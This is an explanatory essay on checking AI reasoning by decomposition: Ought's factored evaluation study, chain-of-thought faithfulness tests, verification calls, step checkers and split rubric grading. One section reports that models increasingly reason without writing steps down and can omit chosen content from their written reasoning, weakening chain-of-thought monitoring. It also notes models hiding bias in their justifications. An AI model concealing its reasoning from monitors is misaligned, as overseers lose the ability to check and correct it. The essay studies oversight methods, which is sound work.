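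| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision (share of accepted claims that were true) | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Recall (share of true claims accepted) | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy (share of all claims classified correctly) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Ought says it restricted the analysis to 49 trees, but its published counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51, so the columns don't cover exactly the same claims.

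The judges couldn't guess the answers from the claims alone. At depth 0, their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they classified 20 of the 51 claims correctly. At depth 2, the method classified 34 of the 49 claims correctly, whereas rejecting every claim would have been correct for 25.

The precision of 0.91 sounds impressive, but it comes from only 11 accepted claims. Ought also chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data, looking for the highest recall that kept precision above 0.8. Other settings gave much worse results at depth 2:

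| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

(The counts in the last three rows follow from the published rates. For the 25th percentile, Ought's text gives nine false acceptances instead of eight.)

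The 1st percentile of seven or eight estimates is almost the same as the lowest estimate, so the best setting gave nearly every judge a veto. A typical tree had about 32 judgements and failed if any was much below 23%. A tree with more judges was therefore more likely to fail, and Ought didn't keep the number of judges constant.

The veto worked because the judges disagreed widely and tended to believe what they read. Even for false claims, their average estimate was usually above 50%, so a low estimate was more informative than a high one. When Ought took the 25th percentile of the judges' estimates for each step, nine of the 25 false claims had a step below 25%, and only one of the true claims did. Rejecting those ten trees would have been right nine times, but would have missed the other 16 false claims.

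The study provides no good evidence that splitting up the arguments helped. Depth 2 did slightly better than depth 1, but Ought says its results don't show whether the two differ significantly. Some depth-2 judges could also read more text, up to 600 characters instead of 400. Most of the improvement over guessing might have come simply from seeing quotations.

### What a quotation leaves out

One of the false claims, simplified, was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". Its supporting quotations were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats".

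Suppose four judges see this step and estimate the chance that the claim is true at 55%, 65%, 70% and 80%. These numbers are made up, but Ought put the probability of the claim given such quotations at over 60%. The 25th percentile is 62.5%, so the step passes at a threshold of 50%. The lowest estimate is 55%, so the step also passes at the setting that worked best in the study. If the other steps pass, the method accepts a false claim.

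Ought doesn't name the film, but the wording matches Vishnevetsky's review of *The East* (2013), which is about an anarchist cell that takes revenge on corporations. The review's line about rich kids describes a cliché about activists that the critic accuses the film of repeating. "Brats" is an insult and doesn't indicate anyone's age. One member of the group is a "Stanford-trained former aid worker", so a reader of the whole review would know the members aren't high-school students.

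The judges' estimates in this example are reasonable for the text they saw, so asking more judges wouldn't help. The rebuttal was supposed to supply the missing context, but it could contain only about 200 characters of quotation, and the clues were in different parts of the review. A judge who read a quotation about the aid worker still wouldn't know whether the worker belonged to the group or how old the others were.

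Ought's main remedy was to let rebuttals contain their own claims, supported by quotations. A rebuttal could then include the claim that the activists are adults and cite the aid worker as evidence. A judge who doubted this could check it in another step.

The same restriction made it hard to point out missing evidence. In another tree, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The subclaims said that the review emphasised the film's politics and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges didn't notice the gap between the subclaims and the claim, and no quotation could show it directly.

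Ought examined nine false acceptances at the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. Judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them, and individual steps were too complex in eight. Ambiguous or figurative language contributed to three. Ought suggested training judges better and making steps simpler, though simpler steps would require larger trees.

Language models have similar trouble when evidence is missing or mixed. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested model judges that could call a claim supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. Four recent models chose "supported" or "refuted" for between 21% and 48% of the 150 claims whose evidence the dataset labels as conflicting. They did so at similar rates when there wasn't enough evidence. When asked separately whether the evidence pointed both ways, two of the models identified the conflict in about two thirds of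 the cases they had got wrong. This suggests using a separate model call to search for gaps, though many errors remained when the models broke down their own judgements.

How a judge splits up an answer also matters. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared model judges that checked each part of a candidate answer with judges that looked in the candidate for each part of a reference answer. Checking the candidate's parts was the weakest way to judge completeness on both datasets that tested it. An incomplete answer can pass this check because every part it does contain can be correct. Looking for the reference answer's parts did best on one of the datasets, but a judge can do this only if someone has already produced a complete answer.

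### The cost of the weakest-link rule

Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so it was willing to reject many true ones. The more steps a tree has, the more likely a true claim is to be rejected. If a valid step passes 90% of the time and the steps are independent, a sound four-step tree passes 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the time. Under the same assumptions, the study's recall of 0.42 would correspond to each valid step passing about 81% of the time.

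Ought hoped eventually to use trees of depth 5. If every claim has three subclaims, the chance that a sound tree passes falls quickly with depth:

| Depth | Steps | If a valid step passes 90% of the time | If a valid step passes 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 66% | 96% |
| 3 | 13 | 25% | 88% |
| 4 | 40 | 1.5% | 67% |
| 5 | 121 | 0.0003% | 30% |

Depth also doesn't automatically make an accepted claim more trustworthy. Suppose that judges pass each valid step 90% of the time, and that every argument for a false claim has exactly one bad step, which they pass half the time. A sound tree is then 1.8 times (0.9/0.5) as likely to pass as an unsound tree of the same size. If half of all claims are true, 64% of the accepted ones will be true at any depth. Larger trees improve on this only if they make the bad step easier to spot, and judges will keep accepting true claims only if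 the valid steps become much easier to judge.

This makes Ought's remedies harder to apply than they sound. At the setting Ought examined, the method rejected 12 of the 24 true claims. In six of those cases, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a reviewer might show that a film is good by describing several scenes, without saying so in any one sentence. Ought suggested deeper trees for such cases, but the argument can fail at each added step.

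Mistakes by the experts contributed to eight of the 12 rejections. Some of their main claims weren't clearly true, and some subclaims were more specific than they needed to be. Under the weakest-link rule, an unnecessary subclaim can cause judges to reject an argument that would be convincing without it. Ought proposed having several people review each claim and tree before the judges saw them. A rule that distinguished essential subclaims from optional ones might also help.

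The rule also treats a judge's doubt about a step the same as evidence against it. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) found that this distinction matters for models. The study split 399 Twitter rumours into 1,169 subclaims and gave a language model the subclaims with a verdict on each. Wrong verdicts did less damage when they erred towards "unverified" than when they were confident.

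In the same study, splitting claims up helped when people had selected passages for each subclaim, but often made the results worse when every subclaim came with the same large block of evidence. The people who selected the passages had read the articles, so someone still had to find the relevant context. In an older test that used the weakest-link rule, *MiniCheck* (2024) reported that splitting claims into two to four facts barely changed GPT-4's performance, although splitting cost two to four times as much.

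Ought's study had other limits. Its own employees wrote the claims and the trees, knew the purpose of the experiment, and were told to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees. Some participants judged several steps of the same tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judgements when people said they had seen relevant context. Ought recommended writing the claims independently of the trees, fixing the settings in advance, and perhaps starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

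Ought didn't carry out this programme. It had ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, and next built Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters. Wei Dai later commented on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) that the results didn't seem very conclusive, and asked what the lack of any follow-up implied about using factored cognition to align AI.

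## Can a model's reasoning be checked one step at a time?

Ought's judges assessed arguments that people had written for them. A language model that reasons in writing produces such an argument with every answer, so separate model calls can check its steps. Sometimes checking the steps is enough to establish that the answer is right. For example, a proof is valid if every line follows from earlier ones, however the model found it.

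People also check reasoning to learn how a system makes its decisions, and this is harder. Suppose a hospital's model gives a patient low priority and lists three mild symptoms as its reasons. If the patient's postcode changed the decision, all three reasons could be true and checking each one would miss the problem. Checking the written steps shows how the model reached its answer only if those steps produced it. Researchers call the degree to which this holds *faithfulness*.

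### Testing whether the steps matter

Because nobody can look up a model's true reasoning and compare it with the written version, researchers change the written version and see whether the answer changes too. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

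In one test, the model had to answer with none of its reasoning, then with only the first sentence, the first two, and so on. The reasoning averaged four sentences. If the model gives the same answer with none of the reasoning as with all of it, the reasoning probably didn't produce the answer. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

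In another test, researchers put a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. One question stated that 30% of the Huhulians, an invented people, own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The right answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. So the model was relying on the written reasoning.

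An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may not have used its written steps, or it may have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down. Either way, the steps don't show how the model reached its answer.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, to test whether longer text helped only by giving the model more computation. The dots didn't raise accuracy. Rewording the reasoning made little difference either, which suggests that its exact wording didn't carry hidden information that the model used. But larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks, probably because they could more often reach an answer without the written steps.

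A third kind of test adds a misleading hint, such as the user saying they think the answer is B when it isn't. If accuracy falls and the reasoning never mentions the hint, the written steps omit part of what caused the answer. Turpin and colleagues introduced tests of this kind in 2023. They also found that models justified answers that were biased against certain demographic groups without mentioning the bias.

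Leaving out a hint doesn't mean that the steps did nothing, though. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes this argument, and applies the dots test to reasoning that had failed a hint test. If *ŷ* is the model's answer with its reasoning and *ŷ*′ is its answer when three dots replace the reasoning, the score is

$$F=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat{y}'\neq\hat{y}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

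Suppose a user suggests 24% for the Huhulian question, and the model misreads the question in a way that leads to 24%. If it would have answered 7.2% without the written steps, the steps produced the wrong answer and *F* is 1. A person checking the steps could find the misreading but not the reason for it. In the hospital, by contrast, the person needs to know the reason.

### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

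Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether decomposing questions makes a model's reasoning more faithful. They used a model with the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. HotpotQA questions combine several facts, and the researchers kept only those with yes-or-no answers. StrategyQA questions require several steps that the question doesn't state. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions.

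They compared five ways of prompting the model:

- **Zero-shot:** the model receives only the question.
- **Few-shot:** it also sees 14 example questions with answers.
- **Chain of thought:** the examples include written reasoning, and the model reasons in the same way before it answers.
- **Chain-of-thought decomposition:** the model writes subquestions and answers them, all in one context.
- **Factored decomposition:** the model writes subquestions, and a separate call answers each one.

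One question was "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?" With factored decomposition, it goes like this:

1. The model receives the question and writes two subquestions, one about when each band formed.
2. Each subquestion goes to its own call, without the original question. The replies are 1996 and 2004.
3. The model receives the replies. If a later subquestion depends on them, it fills them in and sends that subquestion out too.
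4. When the model signals that it has enough, a final call receives the original question with all the subquestions and answers, and chooses "yes".

For every method that used written reasoning, the researchers generated five versions and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest. Chain of thought was the most accurate method overall:

| Accuracy (%) | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
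|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 77.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 83.0 |
| StrategyQA | 71.0 | 79.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 83.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 82.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 61.0 | 74.7 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| Average | 72.8 | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |

Factored decomposition did worse than examples alone on the science questions. These questions often don't need splitting, and answering subquestions in separate calls loses context. The model also sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense on its own, received no useful answer, and repeated it.

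On faithfulness, factored decomposition came out ahead:

| Test | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher is better) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
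| Change in accuracy when every example's answer is A | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

The first score measures how much of the reasoning the model needed before it settled on its final answer. The researchers suspect that the 2.1-point gain in the last row is noise.

Both decomposition methods use subquestions and differ mainly in whether these are answered in separate calls, so comparing them shows what separation adds. Writing subquestions in one context was enough for most of the improvement with inserted mistakes, but it did worse than ordinary chain of thought when the user suggested a wrong answer. Only separate calls helped there, because a call asking when Paramore formed doesn't include the user's preference for "no". By subtraction, accuracy with the wrong suggestion was about 73% for factored decomposition and 65% for chain of thought. Factored decomposition was therefore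 the most accurate of the three reasoning methods on misleading questions, although it was the least accurate on clean ones.

The protection was incomplete because the first and last calls still included the suggestion. In the last call, the model could ignore subanswers that didn't fit. Relying on the written steps also makes a real mistake in a subanswer more likely to reach the final answer.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues stress that none of these tests compares the steps with the model's true reasoning, which nobody can observe. They also tested only one model, and its successors depend on written steps much less.

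### Reasoning that never reaches the page

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

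One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are, not of how long the models took.

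OpenAI found the same trend. Its documentation, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, reports "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor Astra through its written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) suggests that this is partly a side effect of general progress. Models reason better without written steps when their base model has lower *perplexity*, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve this unwritten reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence from several sources that also links lower perplexity to more unwritten reasoning. It notes that Astra is reportedly a *looped* model, which passes text through the same layers repeatedly before producing the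 next word. This gives it more room for steps that never appear as text.

The result with the dots may no longer hold either. In an informal experiment, other researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each problem and had Astra answer without any written reasoning. Its score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 points, from about 77% without the numbers. The numbers contained nothing useful, so the extra text apparently let the model do more computation. If written reasoning can help in this way too, we can't conclude from an improvement in accuracy that the content of the steps was responsible.

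Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. AISI told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning, and 凤凰网 reports that recent models succeeded more often, but had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the tests don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Wang, Low and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. They treat both this control and unwritten reasoning as imperfect indicators of how hard a model is to monitor.

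### How small must a subtask be?

Ought gave each worker about 15 minutes, partly so that any longer train of thought would have to appear in writing. This works reasonably well with people. But Astra can easily do a student's 15-minute mathematics problem without writing anything, so dividing a proof into pieces of that size doesn't guarantee that any of the reasoning inside a piece is visible.

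Making the subtasks smaller soon becomes impractical. In one informal test, Astra could answer questions that linked four or five facts, some fairly obscure, without written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, could link two or three. The question about The Shins and Paramore needs only two dates and a comparison, so a decomposition that made all of Astra's reasoning visible would have to use subtasks even smaller than that question.

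The right size also depends on the kind of work. Another informal study estimated how long people take on tasks that Astra can complete without written steps in half of its attempts. The estimate was about 24 minutes for competition mathematics and about 15 seconds for KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle on a grid. A limit based on one would be wrong by a factor of nearly 100 for the other.

Separate calls still limit the information a model can use in its unwritten reasoning. A model that receives only the question about Paramore can't be swayed by the user's suggestion. But it can use anything it learned in training, and a capable model may guess the purpose of the larger task from a small fragment.

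Nobody can be sure of seeing all the reasoning within a subtask, so it makes more sense to choose subtasks by what someone can check afterwards. A long lemma can be one subtask if it comes with a proof that a program can verify. A judgement about a person's motives may need to be split into much smaller subtasks, each with its own evidence, because the conclusion is difficult to check otherwise. The checks then have to establish that the answer is sound, whether or not the model reached it through the written steps.

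### Checking facts without the draft

The simplest way to check an answer is to give it back to the model and ask whether it is right. The trouble is that the mistake is then part of the context, and the model may repeat it. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues at Meta (2023) avoided this in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. Suppose someone asks for politicians born in New York:

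1. The model writes a draft, which includes Hillary Clinton.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions to check it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. Separate calls answer these questions without seeing the draft. The answer to this one is Chicago.
4. A final call compares the answers with the draft and removes Clinton from the list.

The method depends on models being better at answering a narrow question than at producing a list. In a test of Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, only about 17% of the names it listed in its drafts were right. When asked about each name separately, the model answered about 70% of the questions correctly.

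The best version of the method, which used an additional call to compare each answer with the draft, raised the share of correct facts in short biographies from 55.9% to 71.4%. The average number of facts in a biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. These figures imply roughly nine correct facts before and after, while the number of wrong ones fell from about seven to between three and four. So the method mostly removed errors and added little new information. A stronger model makes fewer of these errors to begin with, so the same gain is unlikely today.

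Separate calls don't help if the model learned the wrong birthplace in training. *Factored Verification* (Charlie George and Andreas Stuhlmüller, 2023) checks summaries of academic papers without relying on the model's memory. It splits a summary into separate claims and asks the model whether the source supports each one. On a benchmark of summaries with planted errors, it classified 76.2% of the summaries correctly, the best result at the time.

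They then used the method to count unsupported claims in summaries that combined several papers. GPT-4's summaries averaged 0.84 unsupported claims and Claude 2's averaged 1.55. After the models revised their summaries in response to criticism of individual claims, the averages fell to 0.46 and 0.95. The true improvement may have been smaller, because a similar automated check both guided the revisions and counted the remaining errors. An error that the check can't detect would remain after the revision and not be counted.

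Like the model judges that checked only the parts of a candidate answer, both methods can pass an answer that leaves out something important, such as a drug's side effects.

### Checking a deduction from its premises

A later step in a chain of deductions can be right only if it follows from earlier ones, unlike the items in a list of facts, which can be checked in any order. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a format for checking such chains one step at a time. The model numbers the facts it starts from, and for each new step it lists the facts and earlier steps that the new one uses. A checking call then receives only those premises and the new step. The researchers had found that ChatGPT was poor at spotting mistakes when it checked a whole solution at once.

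For example, suppose that a traveller wants to know whether she can catch a ferry, and these are the facts:

- **F1.** Her train leaves at 09:00 and takes three and a half hours.
- **F2.** Clocks at the destination are one hour ahead.
- **F3.** The harbour is 40 minutes' walk from the station.
- **F4.** The ferry leaves at 14:00, destination time.

A model concludes that she'll catch it easily. Each row of the table is a separate checking call:

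| Step | Premises the call sees | Claim it checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F1 | The train arrives at 12:30 by the clocks where it left | Follows |
| 2 | Step 1, F2 | It arrives at 11:30, destination time | Doesn't follow: an hour ahead is 13:30 |
| 3 | Step 2, F3 | She reaches the harbour at 12:10 | Follows |
| 4 | Step 3, F4 | She is 110 minutes early for the ferry | Follows |

The mistake is easy to miss in a quick read because the argument deals with the time difference and the rest of the arithmetic is right. The second call has only one thing to work out, and its prompt leaves out the optimistic conclusion, so the conclusion can't influence the answer.

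Steps 3 and 4 pass even though the times they give are wrong, because they follow correctly from a false premise. This is useful because only step 2, where the argument goes wrong, fails. The list of premises also shows the orchestrator which steps to redo. With the right time in step 2, the traveller reaches the harbour at 14:10, ten minutes too late.

A call given so little context may reject a sound step because the model left out a premise. The rejection is often still worth reporting, because nobody has checked the missing premise.

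### Training models to check steps

The ferry needs four checks, but a long mathematical solution may need hundreds, so researchers have trained specialised models to check the steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early example. People labelled about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems. OpenAI trained a model on these labels to estimate the chance that each step is correct, and multiplied the estimates to score the whole solution. When this model chose among 1,860 attempts at each problem, its choice was right 78.2% of the time. Choosing with a model trained only on final answers gave 72.4%, and taking the most common answer gave 69.6%.

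A step checker of this kind is normally given the problem and all the earlier steps, not just a few premises. It can therefore detect when a solution leaves out one of the problem's conditions, which a call with only the listed premises can't do. But its context also includes any confidently stated mistake from early in the solution, which could bias its judgment of later steps.

Human labels are expensive, but later work needed far fewer of them. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model to write out its check of every step before giving a verdict. With 1% of Lightman and colleagues' labels, the model outperformed checkers that were trained on all of them and return only a score.

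Skill at checking mathematics doesn't automatically transfer to other subjects. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *VersaPRM* by using step checkers to weight the votes of several attempts at a question. On multiple-choice law questions, a checker trained on mathematics improved on ordinary voting by 1.3%, and one trained on reasoning from many subjects improved on it by 7.9%. Unlike a legal brief or a policy recommendation, these questions still have one right answer, which makes it possible to produce training data automatically.

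Even in mathematics, checking is hard when a solution has to be a full argument. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a set of solutions to very difficult open-ended problems. People spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps in these solutions. Of the 29 checkers tested, most of the open ones did clearly worse than the leading commercial models.

False alarms also become a problem in long solutions, even when a checker rarely objects to a sound step. Suppose a solution has 50 steps, one of which is wrong, and the checker catches a wrong step 90% of the time and objects to a sound one 2% of the time. On average, it will raise 0.9 correct objections and 49 × 0.02, or 0.98, mistaken ones, so more than half of its objections will be wrong.

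One answer is to check the objections too, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. One model looks for faults in a proof, and a second decides whether those faults are real. The second model's task is easier because the first has already pointed to the supposed fault, much as in Ought's game with two experts. Rewarding the first model for objections that the second confirmed raised the average quality score of its reports from 0.85 to 0.96. A system that used this checking to improve its own proofs scored 118 out of 120 on the problems of the 2024 Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition.

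### Sound steps that don't support the conclusion

All this work on step checkers addresses the problem of accepting a wrong step, but a check can also fail when every step is right. Better checkers and smaller steps help with the first problem, as do several votes on each step if the errors are independent.

Suppose the model had not accounted for the clocks. It would conclude that the train arrives at 12:30, the traveller reaches the harbour at 13:10, and she is 50 minutes early for the ferry. Each step follows from its listed premises, and no checking call receives F2. A very careful call might flag that 13:10 may not be destination time, since F4 mentions destination time. If the timetable had listed only 14:00, no call would contain any sign of the error. Taking ten votes on each step would only raise the orchestrator's confidence in the wrong answer.

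At least one call has to look at the whole argument to catch this. It could receive the question, all the facts and a list of the facts that no step used, and decide whether any unused fact could change the answer. This is trivial with four facts, but with 4,000 pages of evidence, finding the fact that matters could be as hard as the original task. Missing evidence of this sort misled the judges in most of the mistakes Ought examined in its film-review study.

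The last step of an argument also needs its own check. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that the subanswers sometimes supported more than one option, and the model could still choose the right one. In such a case, every subanswer might pass its check, but the final answer must have come partly from something other than the subanswers.

A separate call could try to reach the conclusion from the subanswers alone. A current model may instead rely on information from its training data about which band is older, which would make the test unreliable. The orchestrator can replace the names, so that the prompt includes only that band A formed in 1996 and band B in 2004. It can also swap the two years in the version with the original names and ask again. If the model still answers that The Shins came first, it isn't using the dates.

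## How many criteria should one judging call handle?

Checking each step works for a chain of reasoning, but computer programs and legal memos usually don't take that form. Graders often judge this kind of work with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that the work either meets or doesn't. When the grader is a model and the rubric is long, an orchestrator could put all the criteria in one call, give each criterion its own call, or divide the list into groups.

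### A tree of criteria

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) has some of the longest rubrics. It asks AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers without using the original code. The team wrote a rubric for each paper with one of its authors. Each rubric starts with a general requirement, such as that the paper's core contributions have been reproduced, and repeatedly splits it into smaller requirements, down to pass-or-fail criteria called leaves. One leaf covers whether the agent's code sorts reward values into 32 bins, as the paper describes. The team stopped splitting when an expert who knew the paper could probably check a leaf in under 15 minutes. The rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total.

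Each requirement also has a weight that reflects its importance compared with the others under the same heading. A passed leaf scores 1 and a failed one scores 0. A requirement higher in the tree gets the weighted average of the scores below it:

$$s=\frac{w_1s_1+w_2s_2+\dots+w_ms_m}{w_1+w_2+\dots+w_m}$$

Here is a small example with made-up numbers:

| Requirement | Weight | Leaves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
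| The code is written | 1 | 4 of 4 pass | 1.00 |
| The experiments run | 1 | 1 of 2 passes | 0.50 |
| The results match the paper | 2 | The minor result (weight 1) passes, the main one (weight 3) fails | 0.25 |

The final score is (1 × 1.00 + 1 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.25) / 4, or 50%. Six of the eight leaves pass, but the missing result has a large effect on the score. Under the weakest-link rule from Ought's film-review study, this submission would fail. Averaging makes more sense when the aim is to measure partial progress, and one wrong verdict usually changes the average only slightly.

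Grading a submission took human experts tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues built a model judge that made a separate call for every leaf criterion. Each call received the paper, the criterion and the most relevant files. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the judge matched human verdicts about 83% of the time. It cost around $66 per submission, mainly because the calls used about 50 million input tokens in total. The team also tried having the judge score whole branches at once. In one test this cut the cost to a tenth and hardly changed the score, but the method sometimes worked badly.

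### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. If an expert passes 80 of 100 criteria, a judge that passes everything without reading the work agrees with the expert 80% of the time.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Now suppose that a second judge also passes 80 criteria, but not quite the same ones:

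| | Expert passes | Expert fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 72 | 8 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 12 |

They agree on 84 criteria, so *p*ₒ is 0.84. If the judge had chosen its 80 passes at random, both would pass a criterion 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. The judge that passes everything gets 0, and a perfect judge gets 1.

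In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model and human annotators agreed on 89.3% of 664 rubric items (kappa 0.76). Experts often agree less than this with each other. On the professional tasks in *PRBench* (2025), kappa was 0.589 between two experts and around 0.60 between the best model judges and the experts.

### Dividing the list

Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, used kappa to test how many verdicts a single call should return, a number they call the *decision load*. *Sharding* divides the criteria into groups and gives each group to a separate call. Every call still receives all the evidence, unlike in most of the decompositions described so far.

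They defined four arrangements. The figures in this table are for an imaginary rubric of 100 criteria, with a basic budget of 1,500 tokens per call:

| Arrangement | Verdicts per call | Total budget | Tokens per verdict in each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 100 | 1,500 | 15 |
| One call with the full budget | 100 | 15,000 | 150 |
| Ten calls that each judge everything, with the results combined | 100 | 15,000 | 15 |
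| Ten calls that each judge ten criteria | 10 | 15,000 | 150 |

A divided judge could beat a single ordinary call just because it uses more computation. The second arrangement controls for this by matching the divided judge's total budget and its budget per verdict, so any remaining difference should come from the decision load.

The largest gains were on PaperBench. The researchers took one submission with 116 leaves and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge samples of different sizes. The divided judge handled one criterion per call. The table shows kappa against the expert grades:

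| Criteria | Divided | One call | One call, full budget | Gain from dividing, over full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.748 | 0.631 | 0.708 | +0.040 |
| 16 | 0.731 | 0.671 | 0.691 | +0.040 |
| 32 | 0.757 | 0.569 | 0.636 | +0.121 |
| 64 | 0.746 | 0.599 | 0.632 | +0.114 |
| 116 | 0.789 | 0.604 | 0.598 | +0.191 |

With all 116 criteria, judging each one in a separate call raised kappa by almost 0.2, while giving a single call the larger budget didn't help. But the divided judge's score also rose, from 0.748 to 0.789, even though it always judged one criterion at a time. That rise must come from which criteria were in the samples, so some of the growing gap isn't caused by the number of criteria per call.

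Dividing the criteria also partly made up for using a weaker model. On the same submission, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.75 with the criteria divided, while the stronger Opus 4.6 reached 0.68 in one call and 0.75 with the full budget.

The results for a second submission, with 174 leaves, are less encouraging. Dividing raised Sonnet 4.6's kappa from 0.046 to 0.165, a significant improvement but still barely better than chance. Decision load was only a small part of what made that submission hard to judge.

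The gains were smaller on legal work. Lawyers had graded model-written documents against professional rubrics, and the judges had to do the same with the full source contract, up to 183,000 tokens long, in their context. Over 13 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 0.612 in one call, 0.628 with the full budget, and 0.655 when each call judged four criteria. The uncertainty intervals for both gains only just exclude zero. Weaker judges gained more over a single ordinary call, with Sonnet 4.6 gaining 0.063 and Haiku 4.5 gaining 0.099.

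On clinical trials, asking fewer questions per call helped only the weakest judge, Haiku 4.5. Each trial comes with 22 standard questions about possible bias, such as whether the way patients were assigned to treatments could have distorted the result. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.340 when it answered all of them in one call, with or without the full budget, and 0.416 when it answered one question per call. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.470 in one call and slightly less when the questions were split into groups, whatever the group size. In one comparison, Opus 4.8 did significantly worse with groups of four questions than in a single call with the full budget.

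The budgets in the PaperBench test were less equal than the design suggests. The full-budget call could write up to 8,000 tokens, while the 116 separate calls could write up to 1,500 each, or 174,000 in total. The separate calls probably used far less, since each only had to return a yes or a no. Still, this test alone can't rule out that the higher total limit helped them.

A comparison of group sizes on the same submission is more convincing. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.697 in one ordinary call, 0.734 with one criterion per call, and 0.860 with 32 criteria per call. Covering the rubric in groups of 32 takes at most four calls, whose combined output at the study's usual limit could reach 6,000 tokens, less than the full-budget call was allowed. So dividing the rubric can help without more room for output, though the model has to process the submission several times.

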